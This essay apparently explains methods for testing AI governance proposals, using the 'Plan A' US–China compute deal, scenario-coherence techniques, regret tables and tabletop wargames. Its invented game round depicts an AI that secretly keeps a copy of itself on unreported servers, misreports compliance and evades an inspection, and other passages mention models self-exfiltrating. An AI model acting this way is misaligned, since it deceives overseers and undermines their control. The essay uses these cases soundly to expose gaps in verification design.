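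*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* also gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. It gives a 50 percent chance for a crude slowdown that only limits computing power, and 20 percent for no slowdown. These are conditional forecasts, so they depend heavily on what they assume. The 95 percent figure assumes that governments carry out the plan well, which already excludes many of the ways it could fail. Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of catastrophe assumes only that they adopt it.

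The estimates of hidden chips are also less certain than they look. The supplement on secret projects gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the *world's* computing power, whereas Alexander applies the 1.5 percent to each country's *own* chips. If China owned a fifth of the world's chips (a made-up figure), 1.5 percent of them would be 0.3 percent of the world total, so the supplement's estimate would be larger than Alexander's. *additional research for plan a*, a list of open questions from the team, calls the modelling a best guess and says many of the writers had different intuitions about it.

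### Side effects and their remedies

Writing the plan out in full showed the team that several of its fixes cause new problems. The clearest example is publishing research, which lets outsiders check what companies are doing but can also be used by a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that publishing almost all training code would give the wider world about 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions, and let a secret project use about 38 percent of all progress. If only a closed group of auditors saw the code and released reports, these figures would fall to 40 and 24 percent. With the strictest secrecy, they would be zero and 7 percent.

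"AI 2040: Plan A" chooses openness and, to limit what leaks, calls for progress to come mostly from adding chips, which guards can protect, and less from better algorithms, which anyone can copy. But the world's stock of chips then keeps growing while the deal limits what companies may do with it. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go much faster.

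The team calls this stock "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that how much it matters depends on what one expects without the plan. Someone who is already 99 percent sure that an intelligence explosion will kill everyone loses little if it happens faster. The stock matters much more to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and thinks a chip shortage would otherwise prevent an explosion, because a failed deal could cause one.

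The remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The US builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. American chips also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If the deal fails, neither country can defend its data centres, so each country destroys its own as it leaves and falls back on an agreed reserve of chips that reflects the balance of power before the deal. The writers put the data centres close to the rival because they think distant ones would be more likely to survive or to cause a war.

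Friedman thinks this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear forces deter an attack because enough of them would survive it, but these data centres would be valuable and easy to hit, which might tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. The remedy also makes the plan depend on Mongolia and Canada, which illustrates Dewar's warning that planning adds its own assumptions. One reader could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the stated reason was that Canada is easy to attack.

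Rapid economic growth could also upset the deal. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years, and the US could easily overpower China. In Plan A, countries therefore limit their growth to one doubling a year and confine the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

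This monitoring worries people who care about civil liberties. The writer Ramez Naam argues that the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism", although he accepts that its writers intend the opposite. His comments appear in a long survey of the debate by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

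Alexander answers this kind of objection in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan mainly regulates specialised chips that cost about $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. Combining hundreds of small chips to replace one of these works badly. This reply is good for the early years of the deal but gets weaker later, because Alexander also expects ordinary research computers to eventually be able to train dangerous AI. He admits that preventing this entirely could take measures that seem authoritarian. The writers hope to have finished by then, but if they are late, Naam's objection becomes much stronger.

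Mowshowitz complains that Naam compares the plan with a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. This is fair if superintelligence is coming soon, but Naam doesn't think it is and regards the threat as made up. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who shares that view should oppose the plan.

A related worry is that a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse the deal, because it would give governments the power to decide which algorithms are safe and how companies may use their chips. Kokotajlo thinks the plan makes a dictatorship less likely. He argues that without an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead can't turn its lead into control of everyone else, and that open research makes it harder for a company or president to build secret loyalties into an AI. These protections work only while a president obeys the transparency rules, and in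 one of the games the group played on the plan's premise, the US president became a dictator anyway.

### Can a test assume the politics?

Friedman objects mainly to the rule used to construct the scenario. He argues that if a policy can work only after a big political change, a scenario that assumes the change hasn't really tested the policy. He says the writers imagine an alarmed president rapidly taking command of private companies, even though Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to treaties.

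Kokotajlo defends the plan by arguing that nobody knows what will be politically possible once AI has changed things. He says people in Washington are good at judging what is feasible now but bad at judging what will be feasible in a few years. Mowshowitz gives the example of Covid, when governments closed much of the economy and handed out trillions, measures they would have dismissed in January 2020.

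This is enough to justify assuming that a president might one day want the deal. Most policy analysis reasonably asks whether a policy would work if a government adopted it. But Covid measures were emergency measures, while Plan A has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, with courts and several Congresses involved. Whether American institutions would keep a costly agreement for eleven years is part of whether the policy works, so Friedman is right that a test shouldn't assume they would. The team partly acknowledges this in its estimate of collapse.

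Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, all backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Kokotajlo has moved some way toward this position, saying that the US should have regulated its own companies first.

The rule can also hide what a real government would be tempted to do. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the US government doesn't take over the AI companies in any of the project's scenarios, although the public dislikes the companies and presidential candidates would be competing to offer dramatic solutions. An ordinary equilibrium check would have raised this possibility, whether or not a takeover is a good idea.

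*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by another reader, points out that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing and deter each other from cheating, but not how they would decide what to do about what they see. Kokotajlo replies that they would argue case by case at first, with a good deal of yelling, bargaining and threats, and perhaps develop a more formal process later. He also thinks such disputes could cause the deal to break down, which he considers the second most worrying way for it to fail. A draft procedure would be fairly easy to write and test in the same story.

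Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who gave the team critical feedback on drafts, criticised the plan's presentation in an essay called "Selective Optimism". According to Mowshowitz, Ngo argues that because the scenario is an optimistic forecast, readers can't easily tell which events are aims and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen replied that a supplement separates the two. Kokotajlo says he feels a bit bad about the confusion, and that the team could have been clearer if it had delayed the launch.

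The supplement helps a careful reader, but Ngo's point affects how the scenario can be tested as well as how it is presented. Evidence that governments would act differently counts against an event if it is a prediction, but only shows that governments may ignore good advice if it is a recommendation. Critics can't tell what they have refuted unless the text says which one each step is.

### Would China accept?

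The scenario's own rule is that China has to act in its interests, so doubts about whether China would behave as described are the most direct challenge to it. Friedman argues that there may be no version of the deal that both countries would accept. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which makes the deal attractive to China but probably unacceptable to the United States. China would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment.

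Yishan, a commenter Mowshowitz cites, thinks China might accept equality with the US in AI but not a deal that makes American superiority permanent. The writers' descriptions leave unclear which of these Plan A offers. Alexander calls it an enforced tie, while Kokotajlo says the US keeps its lead in computing power throughout. Perhaps China would accept equal algorithms and fewer chips, but that claim needs its own argument.

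Friedman also criticises the plan's FAQ for suggesting that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once it understands how important advanced AI is. The party's leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

Mowshowitz replies that both countries would gain a great deal from an agreement, and that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them. He concedes that if Yishan is right, there is probably no deal to find, and that the debate needs more Chinese perspectives. His reply shows that agreement is possible, but Plan A needs China to agree within a particular year, on terms that Americans wrote.

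### Tested, argued for or assumed

Some of Plan A's dependencies have been scrutinized much more than others. In the table, "tested" means that somebody has tried to make the dependency fail, either in a branch of the story or in a game. These tests are mild, because the team wrote the branches itself and the games began with both governments already interested in a deal.

| Dependency | Status | Basis |
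|---|---|---|
| The deal withstands serious Chinese cheating | Tested | A branch of the scenario |
| National regulators don't approve dangerous AI by mistake | Tested | A branch in which they do |
| An informal understanding becomes a working deal | Tested | About ten games, some of which ended badly |
| Inspectors can find 98.5 percent of existing chips | Argued for | Supplement on secret projects |
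| Verification tools are ready in time | Argued for | Supplement on verification, which also lists work that is behind |
| The deal lasts for ten years | Argued for | Supplement that puts failure at about 48 percent |
| China prefers the deal to racing | Argued for | The main story and FAQ |
| The US chooses the deal and keeps to it | Assumed | The rule of construction |
| Canada, Mongolia and the chip-making countries cooperate | Mostly assumed | Little beyond the benefits they would receive |
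| Governments can settle disputes about dangerous research | Assumed | No procedure |

The technical dependencies have supplements with numbers that a specialist can check. Most of the assumed dependencies are political, and the team could test some of them with little effort. *additional research for plan a* invites new scenarios that change any of the listed assumptions. A useful scenario would keep the deal as written but give America an ordinary government that has to get the money through Congress, defend the plan in court and hand it over to a president who campaigned against it.

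## Checking coherence and trying the policy in other futures

Apart from a few branches, AI 2040: Plan A tests its deal in only one future. Someone who expects a different future learns little from the story about whether the deal is worth having. They need other futures to try it in, and some assurance that those futures make sense. The AI Futures Project's informal check on incentives helps only if the writer notices the problem. Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances are more systematic, because the analyst has to go through every combination of circumstances. Robust decision making then compares policies across the futures that pass these checks.

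### Striking out combinations

In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the factors that matter, gives each a few possible states, and forms every combination of states. The analyst then looks for pairs of states that can't occur together and strikes out every combination containing such a pair. This is much quicker than judging whole scenarios. With nine yes-or-no factors, one impossible pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of future human technology and how distant observers might detect it, scored 20 pairs for consistency and kept 12, which left three scenarios.

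The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, applied the method to advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG started with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because that would matter mostly through its effect on other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. The nine include whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits on AI development.

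The table gives the four strike-outs that CFG explains. The last column is an interpretation of the reasons.

| Combination struck out | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the US leads China by less than a year, and there is no multilateral agreement | Both leads can't exist while companies lead AI development | Consistency |
| An escalating US–China race without automated AI research | AI would probably not become a national security priority | Plausibility |
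| Neither automated AI research nor a method of aligning very capable AI | Misalignment matters less when AI is weaker | Relevance |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policymakers | Relevance |

Applied to all 512 combinations, these four rules leave 210. Only the first rule is about a contradiction, and whether there is one depends on how the narrow American lead is defined. When CFG explains the rule, it describes that lead as at least a year, which an American front-runner could easily have. In its list of factors, CFG defines the lead as less than a year, which contradicts having an American front-runner but not a Chinese one, since an American company that is behind is also less than a year ahead.

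The third combination can't be incoherent, because it described the real world when CFG was writing. The think tank left out the fourth "not because it is unlikely" but to concentrate on misuse and keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is reasonable for scenarios meant to start discussions, but it is a problem for anyone using them to test a ban on publishing powerful models, because such a ban would do the most harm in futures where powerful open models are mostly beneficial.

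CFG grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines, wrote them out year by year, and revised them after comments from 20 experts. For instance, it had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and added an ending with a long standoff when reviewers objected. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. They are Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits; Big AI, in which a few companies dominate; Diplomacy; Arms Race; and Take-off. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to.

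These scenarios help show what Plan A assumes about the world. In Plateau, governments would be paying to monitor AI chips and restrict research even though no intelligence explosion was coming. In Arms Race, they might never sign the deal. Take-off could leave too little time to build the verification devices. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident makes companies train models more slowly, so the deal has a much better chance of starting. A reader who considers Plateau likely can now see why they disagree with Plan A, though none of these scenarios is a reason to reject the deal.

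### Adding up the influences

Striking out pairs works poorly when the influences are weaker. An agreement without verification technology is still possible but harder to keep, and other circumstances might make up for the lack. Cross-impact balance analysis deals with this by giving each influence a score. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published it in 2006. According to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the website of the Stuttgart group that maintains the method, researchers mainly use it to study energy, climate and sustainability.

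The procedure has four steps:

1. List the factors and the possible states of each.
2. Ask experts how strongly each state favours or hinders every state of the other factors, usually on a scale from −3 to +3.
3. Choose one state for each factor. For every factor, add up the scores that each of its states receives from the states chosen for the others.
4. Keep the combination only if the chosen state has the highest total within every factor. A tie for the highest is enough.

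*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives the example of five people who can agree, disagree or be indifferent about a public question, and who influence one another to different degrees. Of the 243 combinations of opinions, only two pass the coherence check. In both, Tom and Ray have the same opinion although neither influences the other directly, so an analyst who looked only at that pair would see no connection.

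A small invented example can be based on the pause from the AI Futures Project's early draft. Verification technology is ready or not ready, the agreement holds or is absent, and covert training of forbidden systems is rare or common. "Ready", "holds" and "rare" match, as do "not ready", "absent" and "common". The analyst adds each score in the table to the matching state and subtracts it from the other state.

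| Influence of | On verification | On the agreement | On covert training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | – | 2 | 1 |
| The agreement | 1 | – | 1 |
| Covert training | 0 | 1 | – |

In the combination "ready, holds, rare", "ready" gets 1 point from the agreement. "Holds" gets 2 from verification and 1 from the rarity of covert training, for a total of 3. "Rare" gets 1 from each of the other two, for a total of 2. The opposite states have the same totals with a minus sign, so the combination passes. "Not ready, absent, common" also passes, with the same totals of 1, 3 and 2, because every influence is reversed.

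"Not ready, holds, rare" corresponds to the early draft. The missing technology subtracts 2 points from "holds" and the rarity of covert training adds 1, so "holds" scores −1 and "absent" scores +1. The combination fails because "absent" scores higher. It also fails on verification, because an agreement that holds would push governments to get the technology ready. The other five combinations fail too.

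Weimer-Jehle also describes how to move from a failing combination to a consistent one by replacing the losing states. Here, either the governments build the technology, which leads to "ready, holds, rare", or the agreement collapses and covert training then becomes common. The AI Futures Project chose the first path when it added a crash programme to its story. The scores don't show which path real governments would take.

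### What a coherent scenario proves

A combination that fails the test could still occur. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to find possible *stable* futures. Two countries could sign an agreement that neither can verify and keep it for two years before it collapses. Those two years might matter a great deal, but they would not appear among the scenarios that pass.

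Passing the check doesn't make a combination likely either. Both survivors in the example have the same totals, but somebody could reasonably think the one without an agreement is ten times as likely. The scores describe only how the factors affect each other, not where the world will end up. So a coherence check can rule out a scenario, or at least show that it wouldn't last, but it can't rank the scenarios that are left.

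*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a problem for assessing risk. A cautious risk estimate may be too high but shouldn't be too low. If an analyst discards an unlikely but disastrous combination as inconsistent, its risk in effect becomes zero.

The scores are also judgements, and small changes in them can change which futures count as consistent. An expert who agrees with Kokotajlo that the deal doesn't strictly need new devices might lower verification's influence on the agreement from 2 to 1. The same expert might think that governments will develop the technology at the same speed with or without an agreement, and lower the agreement's influence on verification from 1 to 0. With both changes, "Not ready, holds, rare" and "Ready, absent, common" also pass, with a tie in every factor, so there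 are four consistent futures instead of two.

Such a matrix is best used to find the scores on which a conclusion depends and argue about those. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) adds uncertainty and random shocks to test whether consistent scenarios survive when the world differs from what the panel described. This is a good check on the scores, but it can't add a factor the panel never mentioned.

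*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out that both methods also produce an end state and leave out how the world gets there. The paper's program instead generates sequences of events and applies rules to the whole sequence. In a simplified model of the 1973 oil crisis, for example, an oil embargo can continue only while the producers stay united, so checking for unity only when the embargo began would miss a later split. A policy test needs the same kind of rule, because an agreement that requires working inspections requires them in every year it lasts.

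### One policy in several futures

Once researchers have several coherent futures, they can ask how each policy would do in all of them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed robust decision making for questions where experts can't agree on how the world works, what the probabilities are, or which outcomes are better. They recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate electronically and another thought that people would work three hours a day, but nobody at the time could have known which of them to believe.

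Lempert and colleagues therefore look for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. A computer generates anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analyst proposes a policy, has the computer search for futures in which that policy does badly, then revises the policy and searches again.

Analysts measure how badly a policy does in a given future by its regret, the difference between its performance and that of the best available policy in the same future. If they count losses, the regret is the policy's loss minus the smallest loss among the available policies in that future.

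The invented table below covers three futures, in which AI progress is slow, fast or fragmented. Fragmented progress means that many developers in many countries advance without anyone in control. The numbers are losses, so lower is better, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Slow | Fast | Fragmented | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | 1 (0) | 9 (7) | 6 (2) | 7 |
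| Licensing | 3 (2) | 5 (3) | 4 (0) | 3 |
| Treaty | 6 (5) | 2 (0) | 8 (4) | 5 |

Voluntary rules are best if progress is slow, and the treaty if it is fast. Licensing is best only in the fragmented future, but it never does much worse than the best policy. A government that followed the statistician L. J. Savage's rule of minimising the maximum regret, which is the most a policy could fall short of the best one in any future, would choose licensing.

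Changing one estimate can reverse this choice. If, when progress is fast, new models arrive before examiners have finished testing the old ones, the loss from licensing might be 8 instead of 5. Licensing's largest regret would then rise to 6, and the treaty would become the choice because its largest regret is 5.

An extra future can have the same effect. Suppose the researcher adds one in which a president uses control over AI to stay in power, with losses of 3 for voluntary rules, 9 for licensing and 7 for the treaty. The regrets in that future are 0, 6 and 4, and the treaty again has the smallest maximum regret, although the original three futures haven't changed. A researcher who wanted to recommend the treaty could get that result by including this future, and one who preferred licensing could leave it out.

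The rule also ignores any probabilities that people have. If a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance of fast progress, 30 percent of slow and 10 percent of fragmented, the expected loss from the original table is 4.3 for licensing and 3.8 for the treaty. A government that trusted those probabilities should choose the treaty. If it had no good reason to trust them, licensing would be the safer choice, so a government has to judge how good the forecasts are before deciding whether to use the rule.

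Lempert and colleagues know about such problems and don't simply apply Savage's rule. They note that it can be too sensitive to an improbable disaster, and that participants can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to each future. Under their looser criterion, a robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures and several sets of values. The analyst also reports the futures in which the policy fails. In the table, licensing has a regret of 3 or less in all three futures, voluntary rules in two and the treaty in one. These counts aren't probabilities, since an analyst could raise the count for voluntary rules by adding ten more versions of slow progress.

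Improving a policy is often more useful than choosing between existing ones. Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust in their test case, on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, so they looked for strategies that change as information arrives. In the AI example, a government could start with licensing and move to a treaty if progress turned out to be fast. If starting the treaty late raised the loss in the fast future from 2 to 3, the regrets of this combined policy would be 2, 1 and 0, better than any of the original three. But the government would have to recognise fast progress in time, and the verification devices would have to be ready. These requirements correspond to the signposts and lead times in Dewar's method.

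Climate researchers have done this on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 published model structures to work out candidate policies, then ranks the policies by their largest regret across all the structures. As the title indicates, accounting for disagreement between the models favours faster cuts in emissions. The climate team could calculate losses from models that other researchers had already built and criticised. For AI policy, somebody usually has to make the losses up, as in the table above, so exact regrets can look more reliable than the guesses behind them.

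### Use in AI policy, and whose futures they are

So far, AI policy researchers have mostly adopted the idea of preparing for several futures without doing the calculations. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI developments, including the arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the US prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, over winning the race or slowing it down. A regret table could test this argument for robustness by including futures in which winning the race or slowing it down matters most.

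*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the approach to the rules that AI companies write for themselves. These rules state which dangerous capabilities should trigger new safeguards, but they don't cover messier cases, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers and then fails to improve itself. The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, such as a company planning to wait for instructions from a government agency that plans to wait for the company.

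Computer-generated futures are still mainly a proposal in this field. The LessWrong post *Rebooting AI Governance* suggested applying methods for deep uncertainty to AI some time ago, but in June 2026 Drescher still knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance (*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*). Drescher wants someone to build an open model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could then adapt the model to find the conditions under which their plans fail.

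All these methods face the objection that a set of futures reflects the people who made it. CFG excluded experts with direct industry ties to keep its group independent of commercial interests, but this also left out people who might have found some of the scenarios implausible. The group included Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, and CFG took ideas from Kokotajlo's 2021 vignette. Its scenarios are still useful for testing Plan A, but they aren't an independent check on how the plan's writers see the world.

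Generating more futures by computer only partly solves this. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that a program isn't biased toward familiar futures, whereas a workshop produces a few stories that reflect its experts' biases. They gave their program the relations among six countries at the start of 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced futures in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that were at war by 2026. This is encouraging, but the researchers built the model in 2026, when they knew about those wars. In a second test, on shipping, the program generated the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. It can only combine the kinds of events that somebody has written into it.

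Drescher warns that if several think tanks build their strategies on one shared model, they may all fail in the same way when something happens that the model leaves out. Separate groups with cruder methods would at least make different mistakes. Mengesha sees a similar danger in the registry, because companies could try to keep awkward scenarios off the list and officials could try to add ones that extend their powers. The proposed remedy is an independent panel with changing members.

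Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an impossible one, which they can remove later. People who dislike the policy are usually best placed to suggest the missing futures. Ramez Naam, for example, could add a future in which AI stays manageable and a government uses Plan A's monitoring against its own critics. The plan's writers would then have to say how large the loss would be, or explain why that future can't happen.

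## Designing and running a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, players make the decisions that a scenario's writer would otherwise have to imagine. But the organisers still choose the players, the starting situation and the rules, and any of these choices can produce the result even if the policy has no effect.

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise based on AI 2027. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, described one game in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. Adler, one of a dozen people at the table, played the AI. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man played the entire "AI safety ecosystem". According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The group has run more than 30 games, with players who included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional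 staff and journalists.

### The question and the players

Organisers should settle the policy question first, even though the scenario is more fun to design. The sample planning agenda in the UK government's *Exercising Good Practice Annexes* starts with what the exercise should achieve and why, then covers the scenario and each participant's role.

The AI Futures Project's exercise has the broad purpose of exploring how events might unfold if AI develops very quickly. That can help people think, but a policy test needs a question that the players' moves could answer. For example, "Could the US and China keep this draft pause for its first six months if one suspected the other of cheating?" is much better than "Would a pause be good?", which is too vague. The players should also have the draft in front of them, even if it is only a page long, so that they can run into problems with its wording.

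The owner column of the dependency list shows which roles the exercise needs. Organisers tend to cast presidents and forget the people who would carry out their orders. If one person plays a whole company or movement, the exercise can't show disagreements within it. An exercise on a pause could add a chief inspector, or have two players represent the leading AI company, one as its chief executive and the other as its head of security, with different private goals.

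The players can be serving officials or stand-ins. Officials know what their office can sign, how long it takes and whom they would have to call, whereas a stand-in may invent a legal power without realising it. But officials are hard to get for an afternoon, and they may be reluctant to try a strange idea in front of colleagues. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a series with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session. To find out whether a procedure exists, organisers need the people who would have to follow it. If the question is how a foreign government would behave, a specialist on that country is probably better than a domestic official.

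### The starting situation, injects and turns

The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this point because it was the last one in AI 2027 that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thought major government intervention was unlikely before then and that governments would consider extreme moves afterwards.

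This start is too late for testing some policies. AI 2027 reaches superhuman AI by the end of the year, so the players have about eight months, but the verification devices for a pause would take one to two years to develop. If a researcher used this game unchanged to test the pause, the devices would never be ready, whatever the players did. The game has to start earlier to test the crash programme, but organisers who want to test whether the two countries would keep the agreement could assume that the devices work.

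Organisers then write the injects, the new events or information they give players during the exercise. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology gave its players ambiguous intelligence about an incident at an AI lab, followed by escalating developments (*Responding to the Unknown*, 2025). Ambiguity is useful because players, like real officials, have to decide whether to believe a report before they respond to it.

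The best injects remove something that the players' first answer relied on. In RAND's European sessions, criminals exploited a government-backed AI model in the first turn, and in the second an equally capable rival model appeared that anyone could download. Any demands the players had planned to make of the first developer were now of little use. For a policy test, organisers should note beside each inject which dependency it tests, and drop those that only add excitement.

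Each round of Adler's game lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. If a dozen players spoke one at a time, they would get two and a half minutes each, so much of a game like this has to happen in side conversations and private notes. Rounds that represent months also hide short delays. If inspectors must arrive within 14 days, a three-month round can't show what happens on day 15. A round should therefore cover no more time than the shortest deadline that matters to the question, even if the game then covers weeks instead of years.

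### Deciding what the moves cause

Deciding the consequences of the players' moves is called adjudication. A facilitator can do it by judgement, or the organisers can use fixed rules or dice. Adler's game combined these methods. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated, the AI's abilities rose at the pace forecast in AI 2027, and dice set the AI's values at the start.

A facilitator can respond to a move that nobody expected, but must decide in seconds and may rule differently next time. With fixed rules, the same move has the same effect in every game, so the results are easier to compare. But players may start responding to the rules instead of the situation, as may have happened in the RAND mathematicians' game that put a fixed price on a hydrogen bomb. Intelligence Rising, another AI exercise, changed from free-form play to structured rules in 2019, according to Gruetzemacher, Avin and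 colleagues.

Dice suit questions that nobody at the table can answer, such as what values an AI will have. The AI 2027 team believes that nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended, so a facilitator who chose the AI's values would be taking a side on an open question. The organisers still have to guess the odds when they decide which values go with which numbers.

Some exercises barely need adjudication. In RAND's exercises on AGI, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the other players discuss options that their staffs have prepared and recommend one to the president. Open discussion works well for finding out who has the authority to do something, but poorly for finding out whether a rival would cheat, because the players have no opportunity to cheat.

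### One round, move by move

There is no public log of a full round of the AI Futures Project's game. When the group advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a reader interested in the job asked for a write-up because the AI 2027 site had so little about the mechanics.

The round below is a reconstruction. The starting situation, the dice result and the roles of president, chief of staff, safety player and AI are real. The other roles are plausible, and the moves, the timings and the draft pause are invented. Clause 1 of the draft requires each government to stop its companies from training more capable models. Clause 2 requires each company to monitor its own data centres and report every month.

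1. **Before the start.** Adler rolls the dice. His AI isn't evil, but if it has to choose between its own survival and what is right for humanity, it will choose survival. Only the facilitator sees the result.
2. **Minute 0.** The facilitator announces that it is April 2027 and describes the superhuman coder and the theft.
3. **Minute 3.** The president asks the head of the American company how big its lead is. The answer is a few weeks, or nothing if the government interferes.
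4. **Minute 8.** The Chinese leader takes the president aside and offers to sign the draft. In a private note to the facilitator, he also orders his engineers to get as much work as they can out of the stolen model before the signing.
5. **Minute 14.** The president accepts and tells the company to stop training. The head of the company asks under what law. The chief of staff doesn't know, and the president says that the lawyers will find one.
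6. **Minute 18.** The company has too few engineers to write the monthly reports, so its head gives the job to the AI.
7. **Minute 21.** Adler writes to the facilitator that the AI will report honestly on everything except one group of servers, where it is keeping a copy of itself.
8. **Minute 24.** The safety player asks for an outside check, and the company allows a small sample. The facilitator writes down a 30 percent chance that the sample includes those servers, then rolls. The check misses them.
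9. **Minute 28.** The facilitator announces that both countries have reported full compliance and moves the clock to July. The AI becomes more capable.

The draft has a gap in each clause. Clause 1 relies on a legal power that the American players couldn't name, and Clause 2 lets the AI report on itself. The dice decided only whether anyone noticed the hidden copy, so the second gap would exist whatever the roll. A problem that appears only on some rolls is much weaker evidence against the draft.

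### The record and the debrief

To separate the two, a reader needs a record of who did what, what they knew at the time and how the facilitator ruled. Someone other than the facilitator should keep this record and collect the private notes. Players should write down their aims before they hear the outcome, because people easily come up with better reasons afterwards.

In the debrief, the players reveal their secrets and compare what each knew. They can then ask what work to start now, as in RAND's "Day After" exercises. After the invented round, somebody would have to find out whether a president can order a company to stop training, and a lawyer could start on that question the next morning.

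The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide for organisations that use AI or plan to, is particularly good on this part, although its exercises are much smaller. Three to five people, including the facilitator, spend 60 minutes on a problem such as a customer chatbot that has started giving misleading information. They get ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, 30 for injects and ten to agree on actions. Participants first see the scenario on the day. Anyone in the organisation can facilitate, and the facilitator reads out the injects as written.

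The facilitator opens by saying that the aim is to find gaps in systems, not to blame anyone. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. These questions would have stopped the president at move 5. The group finishes with at most three priority issues and one to three actions it could realistically take within a few months, each with somebody responsible. The facilitator then sends round a short summary.

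In this format, participants respond as their own organisation, and nobody plays an adversary such as an angry customer or a supplier with something to hide. The National AI Centre also tells facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works. That is sensible for a firm with a faulty chatbot, but it would rule out move 7 in a test of the draft pause.

A dozen people playing for four hours use 48 hours of their combined time, enough for nine Australian sessions of five people. Several short sessions let the organisers change one thing at a time, such as whether the verification devices are ready, and see whether different people hit the same problem. In a long game, an early mistake can have consequences later, as the hidden copy might by round four. Short sessions are therefore better for finding missing procedures, while a long game is better for testing whether an agreement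 would hold. A group that has time for both should run the short ones first, because they can reveal basic gaps, such as nobody knowing which law applies, without taking up a whole afternoon.

The after-action report, the written account of the exercise and its findings, should be longer than the Australian summary to count as evidence about a policy. It should include the question, the exact draft used, the players' backgrounds, the injects, and the facilitator's rulings and the reasons for them. Without these, a critic can't tell whether a problem came from the draft or from the organisers.

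### Common faults

An employee of an AI company who plays that company in an exercise may defend it instead of playing the role. There is little published evidence on how often this happens. The closest is the Australian guide's warning that participants may want to blame the supplier or concentrate on repairing the tool. In the exercise record, a player who is defending the company makes no concessions in any round and gives reasons that match the employer's public statements. But that player may also be right about what the company would do. The organisers can have an outsider play the same role in another session and compare the two, or give the employee a rival company to play.

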